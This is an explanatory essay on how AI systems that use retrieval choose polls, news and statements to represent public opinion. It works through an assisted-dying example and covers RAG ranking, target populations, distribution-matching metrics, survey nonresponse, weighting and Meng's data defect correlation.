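# Source Selection and Representativeness in Feeding Polls and News to AI Systems

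## How a deployed model learns what people currently think, and who chooses its sources

An AI language model gets most of its knowledge from a large body of text, which its developer (the company that trains it) stops collecting on some date. Information about later events reaches the model only if someone supplies it while the model is running. Source selection is the choice of what to supply. When users ask what the public thinks about marriage, taxes or the death penalty, the useful sources are mostly polls, news reports and public statements. The sources of this kind that a deployed model can retrieve are its *opinion feed*. A feed is representative to the extent that it matches the opinions of the people it is supposed to describe. Even if every document in a feed is accurate, the feed can be unrepresentative because of what it leaves out.

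A *curator* is anyone whose decisions determine what is in the feed or which items appear first. This may be a company, a publisher or a state. A feed usually has several curators, and some of them don't know they are curators.

### Why the training text is not enough

Public opinion can change a lot over time. The American polling company Gallup (2026) has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, with slightly different wording in the early years. In March 1996, 27% of US adults said it should. The figure reached 53% in 2011 and 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 69% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 65% in May 2026. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, attribute most of the fall to Republicans, only 37% of whom now favour legal recognition, while Democrats and independents have hardly changed their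 views.

Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults in May 2026, with a margin of error of ±4 percentage points, so the three-point drop from 2025 could easily be noise. The six-point drop from 71% in 2023 to 65% in 2026 is less likely to be noise. If the 2023 poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between the two polls is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is slightly smaller than the drop.

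A model that knows only its training text can misjudge which way opinion is moving. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the text for Claude Opus 3, an old model, stops at August 2023. The latest reading then was 71%, the high point of a 27-year rise. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have wrongly predicted a further increase.

Newer models have later training cutoffs, but their training data still lags behind current events. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a model released on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June. Ten days after the release, the House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose an assisted death, according to Newsday's *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026), an Associated Press story. MPs had passed an almost identical bill the year before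 by 23 votes. Using only its training data, the model would most likely have described the Commons as in favour of the bill.

The standard remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They showed that replacing the stored documents with newer ones updates what the system can answer without retraining the model.

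### One question, from index to answer

Suppose that someone in Manchester asks an assistant in late September 2026: do people in this country find assisted dying acceptable?

The system looks for documents in an index, a stored collection arranged for fast searching. Lewis and colleagues made theirs from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A commercial assistant normally relies on an index of the web, and for the Manchester question such an index could hold, among a great many other pages, the Newsday story and these four:

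- Ipsos' *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle* (2026) reports a poll of 1,133 British adults on 28–31 August. Under a list of conditions, 68% supported letting a doctor prescribe life-ending medication to a terminally ill patient.
- LifeNews' *UK Poll* (2026), on an American pro-life site, reproduces a press release by the campaign group Right to Life UK. It concerns a poll of 2,071 UK adults by the firm Whitestone Insight on the same four days. The headline has 82% wanting Parliament to "reject assisted suicide".
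- The Tablet's *Public do not support reviving assisted dying bill, poll finds* (2026), in a Catholic weekly, covers an earlier and much larger Whitestone poll, of 10,222 people in May, for a think tank called The Other Half.
- Dignity in Dying's *Support remains overwhelming for assisted dying as public rejects lords delay* is the work of a campaign group on the other side. It publicises a survey by the research organisation More in Common that put support for legalisation at 61%.

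The LifeNews headline does not match its own poll. In that poll, 82% agreed that Parliament should first make sure nobody would feel driven to assisted suicide by a lack of good end-of-life care, a view that many supporters of legalisation could also accept. The same poll found that 68% agreed MPs should pause until the medical royal colleges could confirm that a bill was safe. Over the same four days, another pollster found 68% support for legalisation in principle, and both results may well be right. A model that received only one of the two pages would give the user in Manchester a rather different impression of the country, depending on which page it received.

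Which pages come up depends partly on the search query, which is usually not the user's own sentence. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. It can also use the user's approximate location and saved memories, so "this country" might become "UK". Queries tend to favour pages that use the same wording, though less so in search engines that match by meaning. For example, Ipsos and Dignity in Dying write "assisted dying", while Right to Life UK writes "assisted suicide", so the choice of phrase can affect whose pages come up.

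The software then ranks the passages. In the design by Lewis and colleagues, one neural network turns the query into a list of numbers, *q*, and another turns each passage into a list of the same length, *d*. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, *d · q*. A higher score makes a passage more probable, with the probability proportional to exp(*d · q*). The score mostly reflects how close the passage is to the query in subject. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that two documents on opposite sides of an issue may use much the same words and so get similar lists of numbers. A common method for removing near-duplicates can then drop one of them. Commercial rankings use more than a single score, but outsiders know little about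 them. OpenAI says only that it uses "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable information.

A search system passes on only its highest-ranked results. Lewis and colleagues retrieved five or ten passages per question in training. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a newer arrangement in which the model writes and runs code that filters the search results before they enter its context window, the text it works from. The search engine and the model therefore each leave out some material, and a user who sees only the citations in the answer cannot tell what either left out.

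Last, the model writes its answer. The simpler of Lewis and colleagues' two versions shows plainly how ranking feeds into this. Call the question *x*, a retrieved document *z* and a possible answer *y*. Then

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the retrieved documents. In words: take the probability that the model gives this answer when it has one particular document, weight it by the document's retrieval probability, and add up. Some invented numbers may help. Say the system retrieves the Ipsos page with weight 0.5, Dignity in Dying with 0.3 and LifeNews with 0.2, and the model would answer "yes, most do" with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The total is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.73. Swap the weights of Ipsos and LifeNews and it comes to 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.52. The documents and the model are the same in both cases. Current assistants generally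 take in all the retrieved text at once, so the sum no longer describes them literally.

A deeper problem is that engineers developed RAG around questions with one right answer. Agrawal and colleagues, who work at Amazon, contrast asking for the US corporate tax rate with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. More evidence should narrow the first answer to a single figure, but it should bring the second closer to the real spread of owners' views, which more evidence doesn't remove. Only one of the 36 RAG test sets they surveyed tests whether a system can combine opinions.

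A good answer in Manchester would therefore report the range of results, because "Yes, 68%" is true but leaves out most of what the poll found. Ipsos also found 62% in favour for patients who are not terminally ill but face unbearable physical suffering, and only 31% in favour, with 43% against, where the suffering is mental or emotional. About a third (34%) wanted legalisation only alongside more state funding for end-of-life care, 30% wanted it regardless, and 17% did not want it at all.

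### What polls, news and statements are evidence of

A poll samples people. Ipsos's 1,133 respondents stand in for British adults aged 16 to 75, so the 68% is an estimate of something about the public. How good an estimate it is depends on who answered and on what exactly the pollster asked. (On this subject it seems a pity to have left out everybody over 75.)

News outlets choose which events to report. The Newsday story is excellent evidence that the Commons rejected the bill and that editors thought this worth reporting. It is very weak evidence of what the public thinks, because the vote records the choices of 556 MPs. Judging by Ipsos's figures, a model that treated the bill's defeat as a sign of popular opposition would be badly wrong. Choosing events also leaves room for slant, an outlet's steady tendency to favour one political side.

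A statement shows what one speaker chose to say. Newsday quotes Archbishop Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, calling the bill "wrong in principle". The quote establishes his public position but is weak evidence of what Catholics in general think, for which a curator would want a poll of Catholics. Organisations also cite public figures' positions in their own statements. Right to Life UK's release presents its 82% as support for Prime Minister Andy Burnham's position, while Burnham abstained, saying he did not want to "unduly influence the debate".

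Many pages mix polls with statements. The LifeNews page, for example, is a campaign statement that contains a real poll of 2,071 people. A curator who files the page under polls risks passing on its headline as a finding, but would lose the survey by filing it under statements. It is safer to take the question and the figures from the pollster's own tables.

### Who makes the choices

Somebody has made a choice at every step the Manchester question went through.

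- The developer trains the model, and with it the habits that govern when it searches, how it words queries and which results it keeps.
- The owner of the search index decides what to collect and how to rank it. This is often another company: OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing.
- The publisher can admit the crawler (the program that collects pages for the index), block it, or supply articles directly, as partners do in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*.
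- The operator, who runs the model in a product and writes its standing instructions, can make it search more or less readily and can allow or block particular sites.
- The user words the question, and "assisted suicide" in the question may well survive into the query.
- Outsiders publish material in the hope that searchers will find it. The press releases of the two campaign groups are ordinary examples.

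One company can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does by both developing and operating ChatGPT. Some roles carry much more power than others. An operator using Anthropic's search tool can exclude the rest of the web with a one-line list of allowed sites, whereas a user's phrasing affects one conversation.

### General assistants as the main evidence

A developer could keep a model's picture of public values up to date without searching the open web, by maintaining a feed of sound polls and a deliberately varied set of news outlets. The search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic document are general-purpose, handling restaurant bookings and share prices as well as politics. Agrawal and colleagues built an index designed to preserve the spread of opinion, but it was for online sellers' forums and hotel reviews. The evidence on news and politics comes from general assistants with web search.

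That limits what anyone can conclude about a purpose-built feed. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models for the latest online news on 24 topics. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put specific factual questions about new headlines to six chatbots, usually within a day of publication. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 real conversations on a site where users compare AI search systems, and found that 9% of the 366,000 citations went to news outlets. Studies like these reveal a lot about which outlets a search system returns and whether it gets the facts right, but they do not measure how closely an answer about public opinion matches what the public thinks.

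Results also do not carry over easily from one company to another. Yang compared the mix of news outlets that different models cited, on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. Models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99 against each other, and models from different providers scored between 0.11 and 0.58. The products change quickly too. The audit by Minici and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all now several generations old.

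Minici and colleagues estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of chatbot queries seek news. They searched the English-language prompts in three public collections of chat logs for wording typical of news requests, and found it in 4.99% of prompts in one collection (23,863 of 478,498), 2.29% in a much larger one and 1.31% in the third. They regard this as a lower bound, but the error could run in either direction, because wording patterns miss requests phrased in other ways and can also catch prompts that have nothing to do with news. Applied to the 2.5 billion messages a day that they cite for ChatGPT, the range is roughly 33 to 125 million messages daily. Questions about what people think overlap only partly with news requests. The question from Manchester mentions neither news nor anything recent, so a search for news wording would probably have missed it.

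## Stating whose opinion is to be represented and measuring the gap

The user in Manchester asked about "people in this country", which could mean several populations. Ipsos polled Great Britain and Whitestone Insight polled the whole UK, but the bill covered only England and Wales. Both polls therefore include Scottish opinion, even though the bill would have changed nothing in Scotland. The pollsters did nothing wrong, but a poll can only be representative of a particular population, so a curator has to decide which population to represent before choosing any sources.

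### Which people

The usual candidates are the product's own users, a country's citizens, all the adults who live there, and the adults of the whole world. An invented poll shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that 80% of people under 35 favour some policy, along with 60% of those aged 35 to 64 and 40% of those aged 65 or over. The overall figure then depends on how many people of each age the target population contains:

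| Target population | Under 35 | 35–64 | 65 and over | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30% | 45% | 25% | 61% |
| Users of the assistant | 60% | 35% | 5% | 71% |
| People who vote | 15% | 45% | 40% | 55% |

The figures differ because each row covers a different group, not because anyone changed an answer. A feed that reports 61% is right about adults, ten percentage points too low for users and six too high for voters. Interviewing more people would not resolve the disagreement, which is over which group's opinion to estimate.

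For a question about what a country thinks, all adult residents seem the safest default. A company can study its own users most easily, but they are the hardest group to defend as a target because the "public" would change whenever the company gained new customers. Voters make more sense when the question is about an election.

Even professional surveys can be unclear about whether they cover all residents or only citizens. The World Values Survey has studied people's views on politics, religion and morals around the world since 1981, and its sampling rules have varied. The rule for earlier waves was to cover all residents aged 18 to 85, citizens or not, according to IHSN, a catalogue of household surveys. For the current wave, WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* gives no upper age limit, and requires samples to cover residents where migrants make up more than half the population. That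 seems to let national teams leave non-citizens out elsewhere. In a country where 40% of adults are foreign workers, leaving them out would greatly change whose opinions the survey represents.

A curator who chooses to represent the whole world must also decide whether to give equal weight to countries or to people. Suppose 40% agree with a statement in a country of 1.4 billion, and 80% agree in a country of 80,000. Averaging the two countries gives 60%, while averaging all the people gives about 40%. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) suggests the average human distribution as the ideal target for a language model, on the grounds that no model can match every country at once. That average might suit a question that isn't tied to a place, but it would be a strange answer to give someone in Manchester or Cairo.

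### Passing opinion or lasting value

In Gallup's polling, support for same-sex marriage rose by 38 points over thirty years and fell by six over the last three. Both are honest summaries, but a reader who wants to know what Americans have come to believe mostly needs the thirty-year change, while one interested in what is happening this year needs the three-year change.

Agrawal and colleagues note that a change of policy can set off an immediate backlash that later dies down. They leave open how to tell such reactions from lasting shifts, and their own framework treats opinion as fixed. No one can tell the two apart from a single poll, because the difference depends on what people say later. A workable rule is to use the feed to support a statement about *values* only when the same question has produced similar answers on several occasions, some of them years apart, and to attach a date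 to everything else. The drawback is that the feed will keep describing the old value for quite a while after people really have changed their minds.

### One answer or a spread of answers

The curator also has to decide whether the model needs an average or the whole range of views. Agrawal and colleagues argue for the range by distinguishing *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough and shrinks with more evidence, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is variation in the thing itself that more evidence can only help us describe.

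Two formulas express their contrast between the corporate tax rate and small business owners' opinions. Let θ stand for whatever the system is trying to learn and D for its stored documents. As D grows, belief about the tax rate should pile up on the true value, θ\*:

P(θ | D) → δ(θ − θ\*)

where δ means that all the probability sits at one point. Belief about the owners should settle on the spread of views in the population:

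P(θ | D) → P_pop(θ)

Ordinary RAG rewards documents that reduce the system's uncertainty about the answer. This works for a question about the tax rate, but for a question about the owners' opinions, it rewards leaving out dissent.

Opinion questions still involve some epistemic uncertainty. If support in a poll is 60%, give or take four points, more interviews will reduce the margin of error but not the disagreement among the public.

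### The Wasserstein distance, by hand

To preserve a spread, a curator needs some way to say how far one spread is from another. Agrawal and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the share of people moved, multiplied by how far they move. Take a public that is 20% against a proposal, 20% neutral and 60% for it, and score those positions −1, 0 and +1. Two searches return these sets of documents:

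| | Against (−1) | Neutral (0) | For (+1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Set A | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.00 |
| Set B | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.40 |

Set A has 25 percentage points too many opponents. Moving 10 points one step to "neutral" adds 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to the distance, and moving 15 points two steps to "for" adds 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, so the total distance is 0.40. Set B has 40 points too many neutrals. Moving half of this excess one step to "against" and the other half one step to "for" gives a distance of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40.

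When the options lie in a row, a shortcut is to add up the shares from the left and compare the running totals. The public's totals are 20% and 40%. Set A's are 45% and 55%, so its gaps from the public are 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.40. Set B's are 0% and 60%, so its gaps are 0.20 and 0.20, which also add up to 0.40.

The two sets therefore tie, although they are wrong in different ways. Set A more than doubles the share of opponents and turns a clear majority into an even split. Set B contains no opponents, although one person in five is opposed. Its mean is exactly the public's, so checking only the mean would miss the error, and a model working from Set B could tell the user that nobody objects.

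The formal objective that Agrawal and colleagues propose makes this slightly worse. Their test uses the plain distance, W₁, but the objective uses W₂, which squares each distance moved, averages the squares and takes the root. Squaring gives long moves more weight, so the smallest repair to set A is now to move 20% from against to neutral, 5% from against to for, and 10% from neutral to for. The average is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50, whose root is 0.71. For set B, the average is 0.40, whose root is 0.63. By W₂, set B is therefore better than set A, even though it leaves out the opponents. A curator who cares about minorities should look at the shares as well as the distance.

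A small set of documents can miss a minority opinion even when the selection is unbiased. If the software drew five documents at random from this public, each containing one person's opinion, the chance of getting no opponent would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance would be 11% with ten documents and about 1% with twenty.

### Coverage, fidelity and fairness

Agrawal and colleagues combine three distances into one quantity that a good system would keep low:

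L = W₂(P_pop, P_R) + α · W₂(P_pop, P_reader) + β · max_g Δ_g

The first term is *coverage*, the distance between opinion in the population (P_pop) and opinion in the retrieved documents (P_R). The second is *fidelity*, which compares P_pop with P_reader, the spread of opinion that a reader would infer from the finished answer. Even with perfect coverage, if the model writes "the public supports the proposal", a reader who takes this to mean everybody is 0.60 away from the truth by the plain distance.

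The last term is *fairness*. For each group g, such as women or pensioners, Δ_g is the distance between that group's real opinions and its opinions as they appear in the documents:

Δ_g = W₂(P_pop(· | g), P_R(· | g))

The maximum picks out the worst-served group, and α and β are positive weights that set how much fidelity and fairness matter. If no document comes from a group, the maximum has nothing to compare for that group, so a designer needs a separate rule that treats an absent group as the worst case.

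The formula also needs adjusting for polls, because it places each document at a single point on the scale of opinion and gives every document the same weight. This suits hotel reviews, where each document usually gives one guest's opinion. In the Manchester index, it would reduce Ipsos's 1,133 respondents to a single opinion in favour of legalisation, with the same weight as one press release. A curator should enter a poll as its full set of answers and give it much more weight.

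### The test on sellers and hotel guests

The full objective is impractical to optimise directly, so Agrawal and colleagues tested a simpler system aimed at coverage. They used six months of posts by about 8,000 people on forums for online sellers, and 6,256 reviews of three hotels. A language model picked out each topic a writer mentioned and labelled the writer's feeling about it and the strength of that feeling. The software then stored a separate entry for each topic, with its labels, in an index. They tested this index and an ordinary index of the same text on 105 questions.

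At 20 documents per question, the labelled index returned a mix of sentiment closer to that of the whole collection in every comparison. The distance fell by 18% for the forums and by 24%, 40% and 48% for the hotels. The forum drop, the smallest, was from 8.87 to 7.24, apparently on a scale from −30 to +30. The paper lists the forum results as statistically significant at 10, 40 and 60 documents but not at 20.

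Meanwhile, coverage of some author groups fell. Documents from the ordinary index covered 78.3% of sellers' revenue bands on average, compared with 68.1% for the labelled index, and coverage of experience levels fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute much of the ordinary index's variety to off-topic posts. Among posts that mentioned the topic, the labelled index had higher coverage, up from 42.9% to 47.0% for revenue and from 40.5% to 53.3% for experience. The explanation is plausible, but the labelled index also returned 43% more posts on the topic, and a larger set of posts tends to include more groups whatever the method.

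Two of the other results are weaker than they look. One measure treats a larger standard deviation of sentiment as better coverage, so set A, at 0.95, scores higher than the public itself, at 0.80. The other result comes from five colleagues of the researchers, who compared 48 pairs of answers and preferred those from the labelled index 79.2% of the time. They were judging which answer better reflected a diverse range of opinions, so the vote measures an impression of variety, and nobody checked whether readers got an accurate sense of the proportions.

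The main weakness is P_pop, the estimate of the population's opinions. Agrawal and colleagues had no poll of sellers or hotel guests, so they estimated it from the stored documents. If a forum mostly attracts angry sellers, its posts might be 60% against a policy, 20% neutral and 20% for, while sellers as a whole are 20% against, 20% neutral and 60% for. A search that reproduced the forum's mix exactly would get a distance of zero, the best possible result, despite being 0.80 away from the opinions of sellers as a whole. The convergence argument has the same flaw. As a collection grows, the system's belief converges to the opinions in the collection, which match the population's only if the collection is a fair sample.

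Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a biased corpus would break the assumption. Such bias would also undercut their answer to the worry that such a system would amplify fringe views. They reply that the system shows each view in proportion to its prevalence, but they measure prevalence in the index, which a campaign can raise by publishing more. This makes the method nearly unusable for an opinion feed unless P_pop comes from another source, ideally a survey whose respondents did not select themselves by writing online.

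### Value surveys as a yardstick

The World Values Survey is a popular choice. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page from GESIS, a German social science archive, lists 97,220 interviews in 66 countries and territories for the seventh wave, or nearly 1,500 each on average. With a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about ±2.6 points for the country and about ±11 points for a group that makes up 5% of it. The fairness term is therefore hard to measure for small groups, which are the most likely to be left out.

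The data are also old. Waves are five years apart according to WVS Indonesia, and five to ten according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026). The American interviews for the seventh wave were held in April and May 2017 and the Indian ones in June and early July 2023, so two countries in the same wave can be six years apart. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, describes a £1 million grant for the British part in 2026, with random sampling.

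Language narrows the sample too. The Indian interviewers worked only in Hindi, which a large part of the country does not speak. A curator who uses the result to represent India has dropped people who don't speak Hindi from the target population.

Liu and colleagues used such a survey to measure this gap. They asked several models to estimate the distribution of answers to 144 of its questions, and scored each model against each country as 1 − W₁/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and 1 is a perfect match. (Sets A and B would both get 0.80.) DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.786 against Egypt. On a question with four options, those scores correspond to distances of about 0.31 and 0.64 of a step. It scored only 0.817 against China when the questions were in English, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whose opinions its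 model reproduces. The models answered without retrieving anything, so these scores are a baseline that a feed should improve on.

Matching the public's answers to each question separately can still misrepresent the people who gave them. If half the public supports policy X and half supports policy Y, the two groups of supporters could be the same people or entirely different people. Williams and colleagues also compare how answers to different questions correlate. They tested a small model in two versions, one instructed to answer as a member of a given group and one trained on posts from that group's online forums. The trained version came closer to human answers on single questions, the instructed version did marginally better on the correlations, and neither reproduced the human pattern. They calculated the correlations from the averages of only ten overlapping groups, so the ranking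 of the two methods is uncertain. The general point is still sound, and a curator can act on it by collecting cross-tabulations or individual answers along with the headline figures.

### Whether there is an opinion to represent

All of this assumes that the public has opinions and that polls find them. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted this in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973). He largely accepted the pollsters' samples but objected to three assumptions: that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

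His evidence on the last of these came from the files of French polling institutes, which had asked fewer than twenty questions about education between 1960 and 1963, and more than two hundred after the upheaval of May 1968. In his view, pollsters took up education when it became a problem for politicians, and the questions reflected the politicians' concerns. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether teaching should change.

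Bourdieu also attacked dropping people who give no answer. In his example, 20% approve of a government, 50% disapprove and 30% do not reply. Leaving out the 30% raises disapproval from 50% to 71%. On Ipsos's question about assisted dying for mental or emotional suffering, 26% of respondents took neither side, so how such people are counted matters for a feed.

*Policing Opinions* describes the opposite view, that public opinion simply is what polls measure. This is hard to accept when two polls over the same four days could give such different pictures of the country. Bourdieu was less sweeping than his title. He allowed that polls can be useful if researchers treat them rigorously, and that they capture opinion quite well in stable times, though they don't show how it will change in a crisis.

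Bourdieu thought that politicians respond to "mobilized opinion", the views of organised and influential people. News and public statements already supply plenty of these views. Without polls, a feed would contain even less of what everybody else thinks, so his argument is better taken as a reason to label polls and mobilized opinion separately than as a reason to exclude polls.

The American political scientist Philip Converse raised a related doubt in 1964. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and answered more or less at random, giving what researchers call *non-attitudes*.

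Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed vague questions for the inconsistency Converse had seen, and estimated that their wording alone accounted for nearly all of it. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe this as the theory that people have stable "true attitudes" hidden by measurement error. If it is right, combining several questions on a subject should reveal those attitudes.

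Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested this on several panels, including one of 475 Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976. Combining four economic questions raised the average correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, but the gain was very uneven. With the questions combined, the correlation was 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate stood to the left on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who got none right. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. That favours Converse, although the share will differ by subject. Assisted dying, for example, is very different from economic policy, because many people have watched a parent die.

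Random answers to a question with two options pull the result toward 50%. Suppose 30% of the public has a settled view on some policy, with four in five of them in favour, and the other 70% answer at random. The poll will show 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 50% = 59% support. It will probably show about 59% next year as well, so steady results don't prove that individuals have made up their minds. Curators therefore have reason to prefer polls that offer "don't know" as an answer and publish how many chose it, and to look for surveys that question the same people again. The model could then tell a user that most people have no settled view, which may be the most accurate answer available on many policies.

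## Choosing polls: sampling, nonresponse and question wording

A poll that covers the right population and lets people answer "don't know" can still mislead because of who replied or what the pollster asked.

*Sampling error* is the difference between a random sample and the public that arises by chance. A random sample of 1,000 adults will usually have a slightly higher or lower share of supporters of a proposal than the public does. When opinion splits evenly, the margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is about 98/√*n* percentage points. That gives ±2.9 points for 1,133 people, the size of the Ipsos poll on assisted dying, and ±1.0 for 10,222, the size of Whitestone's poll in May. A published margin normally covers only sampling error.

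*Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a poll differ in opinion from those who don't, and it doesn't shrink as the poll grows. If half the public supports a policy, and supporters answer the pollster 3% of the time and opponents 2.5% of the time, then contacting 1,000 of each yields answers from 30 supporters and 25 opponents. The poll therefore shows 54.5% in favour (30/55). Contacting a thousand times as many people would still give 54.5%, but with a much smaller margin of error.

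A random sample of *n* people has a typical error (one standard deviation, about half the margin of error) of 50/√*n* points. This equals the 4.5-point bias when *n* = 121, so a poll with that bias is no more accurate than a random sample of about 121 people, even if a million people answer it.

A curator can also calculate how much more likely supporters would have to be to respond to create a false majority. For Ipsos's 68% to come from a public split 50–50, supporters would have to be about 2.1 times (68/32) as likely to answer as everyone else, which is hard to believe. For a result of 54%, a ratio of 1.17 would be enough, slightly less than the 1.2 in the example.

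### Response rates and weighting

According to Strength In Numbers (2026), an American polling newsletter, the most rigorous surveys now get response rates between 1.6% and 3.4%. It reports that the response rate for Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018.

The published rate can look much higher than that. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a July 2026 survey reports that 3,554 of the 4,173 people invited took part, or 85%. But everyone invited belonged to a standing panel and had already agreed to take surveys. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%.

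A high response rate doesn't guarantee an accurate poll. The American National Election Study, an academic survey, had a 36.7% response rate in 2020 but showed Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points, and he won by 4.5. The study's team later found that Trump supporters had been less likely to answer, even after adjusting for demographics and geography.

Pollsters' main remedy is *weighting*, which means counting respondents from underrepresented groups more heavily and those from overrepresented groups less. It works well if the people who answer are typical of their group, even when some groups answer more often than others. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a country, and 70% of them support a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support is 52%. If graduates are twice as likely to answer, the raw poll will show 57%, and weighting graduates to 40% of the sample corrects the result to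 52%.

If supporters in both groups are also 1.2 times as likely to answer as opponents, the poll will show about 74% support among graduates and 44% among the rest, and weighting will give 56%. Weighting by education corrects the share of graduates in the sample, but it can't fix the remaining error, because supporters are overrepresented within each group. Enns and Marshall of the polling firm Verasight, in an argument summarised by Strength In Numbers, add that weighting can even make things worse. If the few less-educated people who answer are unusually interested in politics, weighting gives them more influence.

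In 2016 most American polls had too many college graduates, who leaned Democratic, and many more pollsters then began weighting by education, as *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* recounts. In 2020 the polls overstated Democratic support again. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, notes that even polls that adjusted for education, ethnicity and party were off by about 2 points. He infers that the respondents within those categories still did not fully represent the voters.

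Weighting also involves choices with no single right answer. When Strength In Numbers reweighted its own May to July 2026 polls in several defensible ways, the Democrats' lead in the race for the House of Representatives ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points. The margin of error does not account for this variation.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that separates the effect of a poll's size from the effect of who answers:

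error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here *N* is the population size and *n* is the number of people who answered. The last term, σ, is the spread of opinion, measured by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question, σ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the public splits evenly. It is zero when everyone agrees, in which case one person's answer would be enough.

The first term, ρ, is the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person answered the poll and whether they support the policy, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. If supporters are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the poll overstates support.

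Meng derived the formula by rearranging the definition of an average, so it is exact for random samples, opt-in polls and any other set of records, as long as the recorded answers are true.

In a country of 50 million adults, a poll of 1,100 people with the response rates from the earlier example has a middle term of about 213. An error of 0.045 then implies that ρ = 0.045/(213 × 0.5), or about 0.0004. Most research would treat a correlation that small as negligible. But random sampling would typically produce one of only about 1/√*N*, or 0.00014, by chance, so the biased poll's error is about three times as large as a random sample's would typically be.

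Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump in a large online survey about the 2016 presidential election. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Calculating ρ requires knowing the true answer, which is usually unavailable for opinions. ρ is also specific to each question, so a low ρ on voting doesn't guarantee a low ρ on religion.

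### Surveys that could be checked

Vaccination against COVID-19 was a rare subject on which the truth was available, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of the doses given. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared those counts with three surveys of American adults:

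| Survey | Typical size | Whom it invited | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Households with a mobile number or email address on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | An online panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

Both of the large surveys overestimated how many people had received a first dose. By the formula 50/√*n*, a random sample of about nine people has an expected error of 17 points. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April, though its margin of error was too small to see on their chart. The CDC figure fell within the Axios-Ipsos poll's margin of error in 10 of 11 waves.

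Both large surveys sent out their invitations at random, so their errors came from whom they could reach and who replied. Weighting explains some of the difference. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people with no schooling beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults. The Census Bureau did weight by education and matched the 39% exactly, but its estimate was still off by 14 points.

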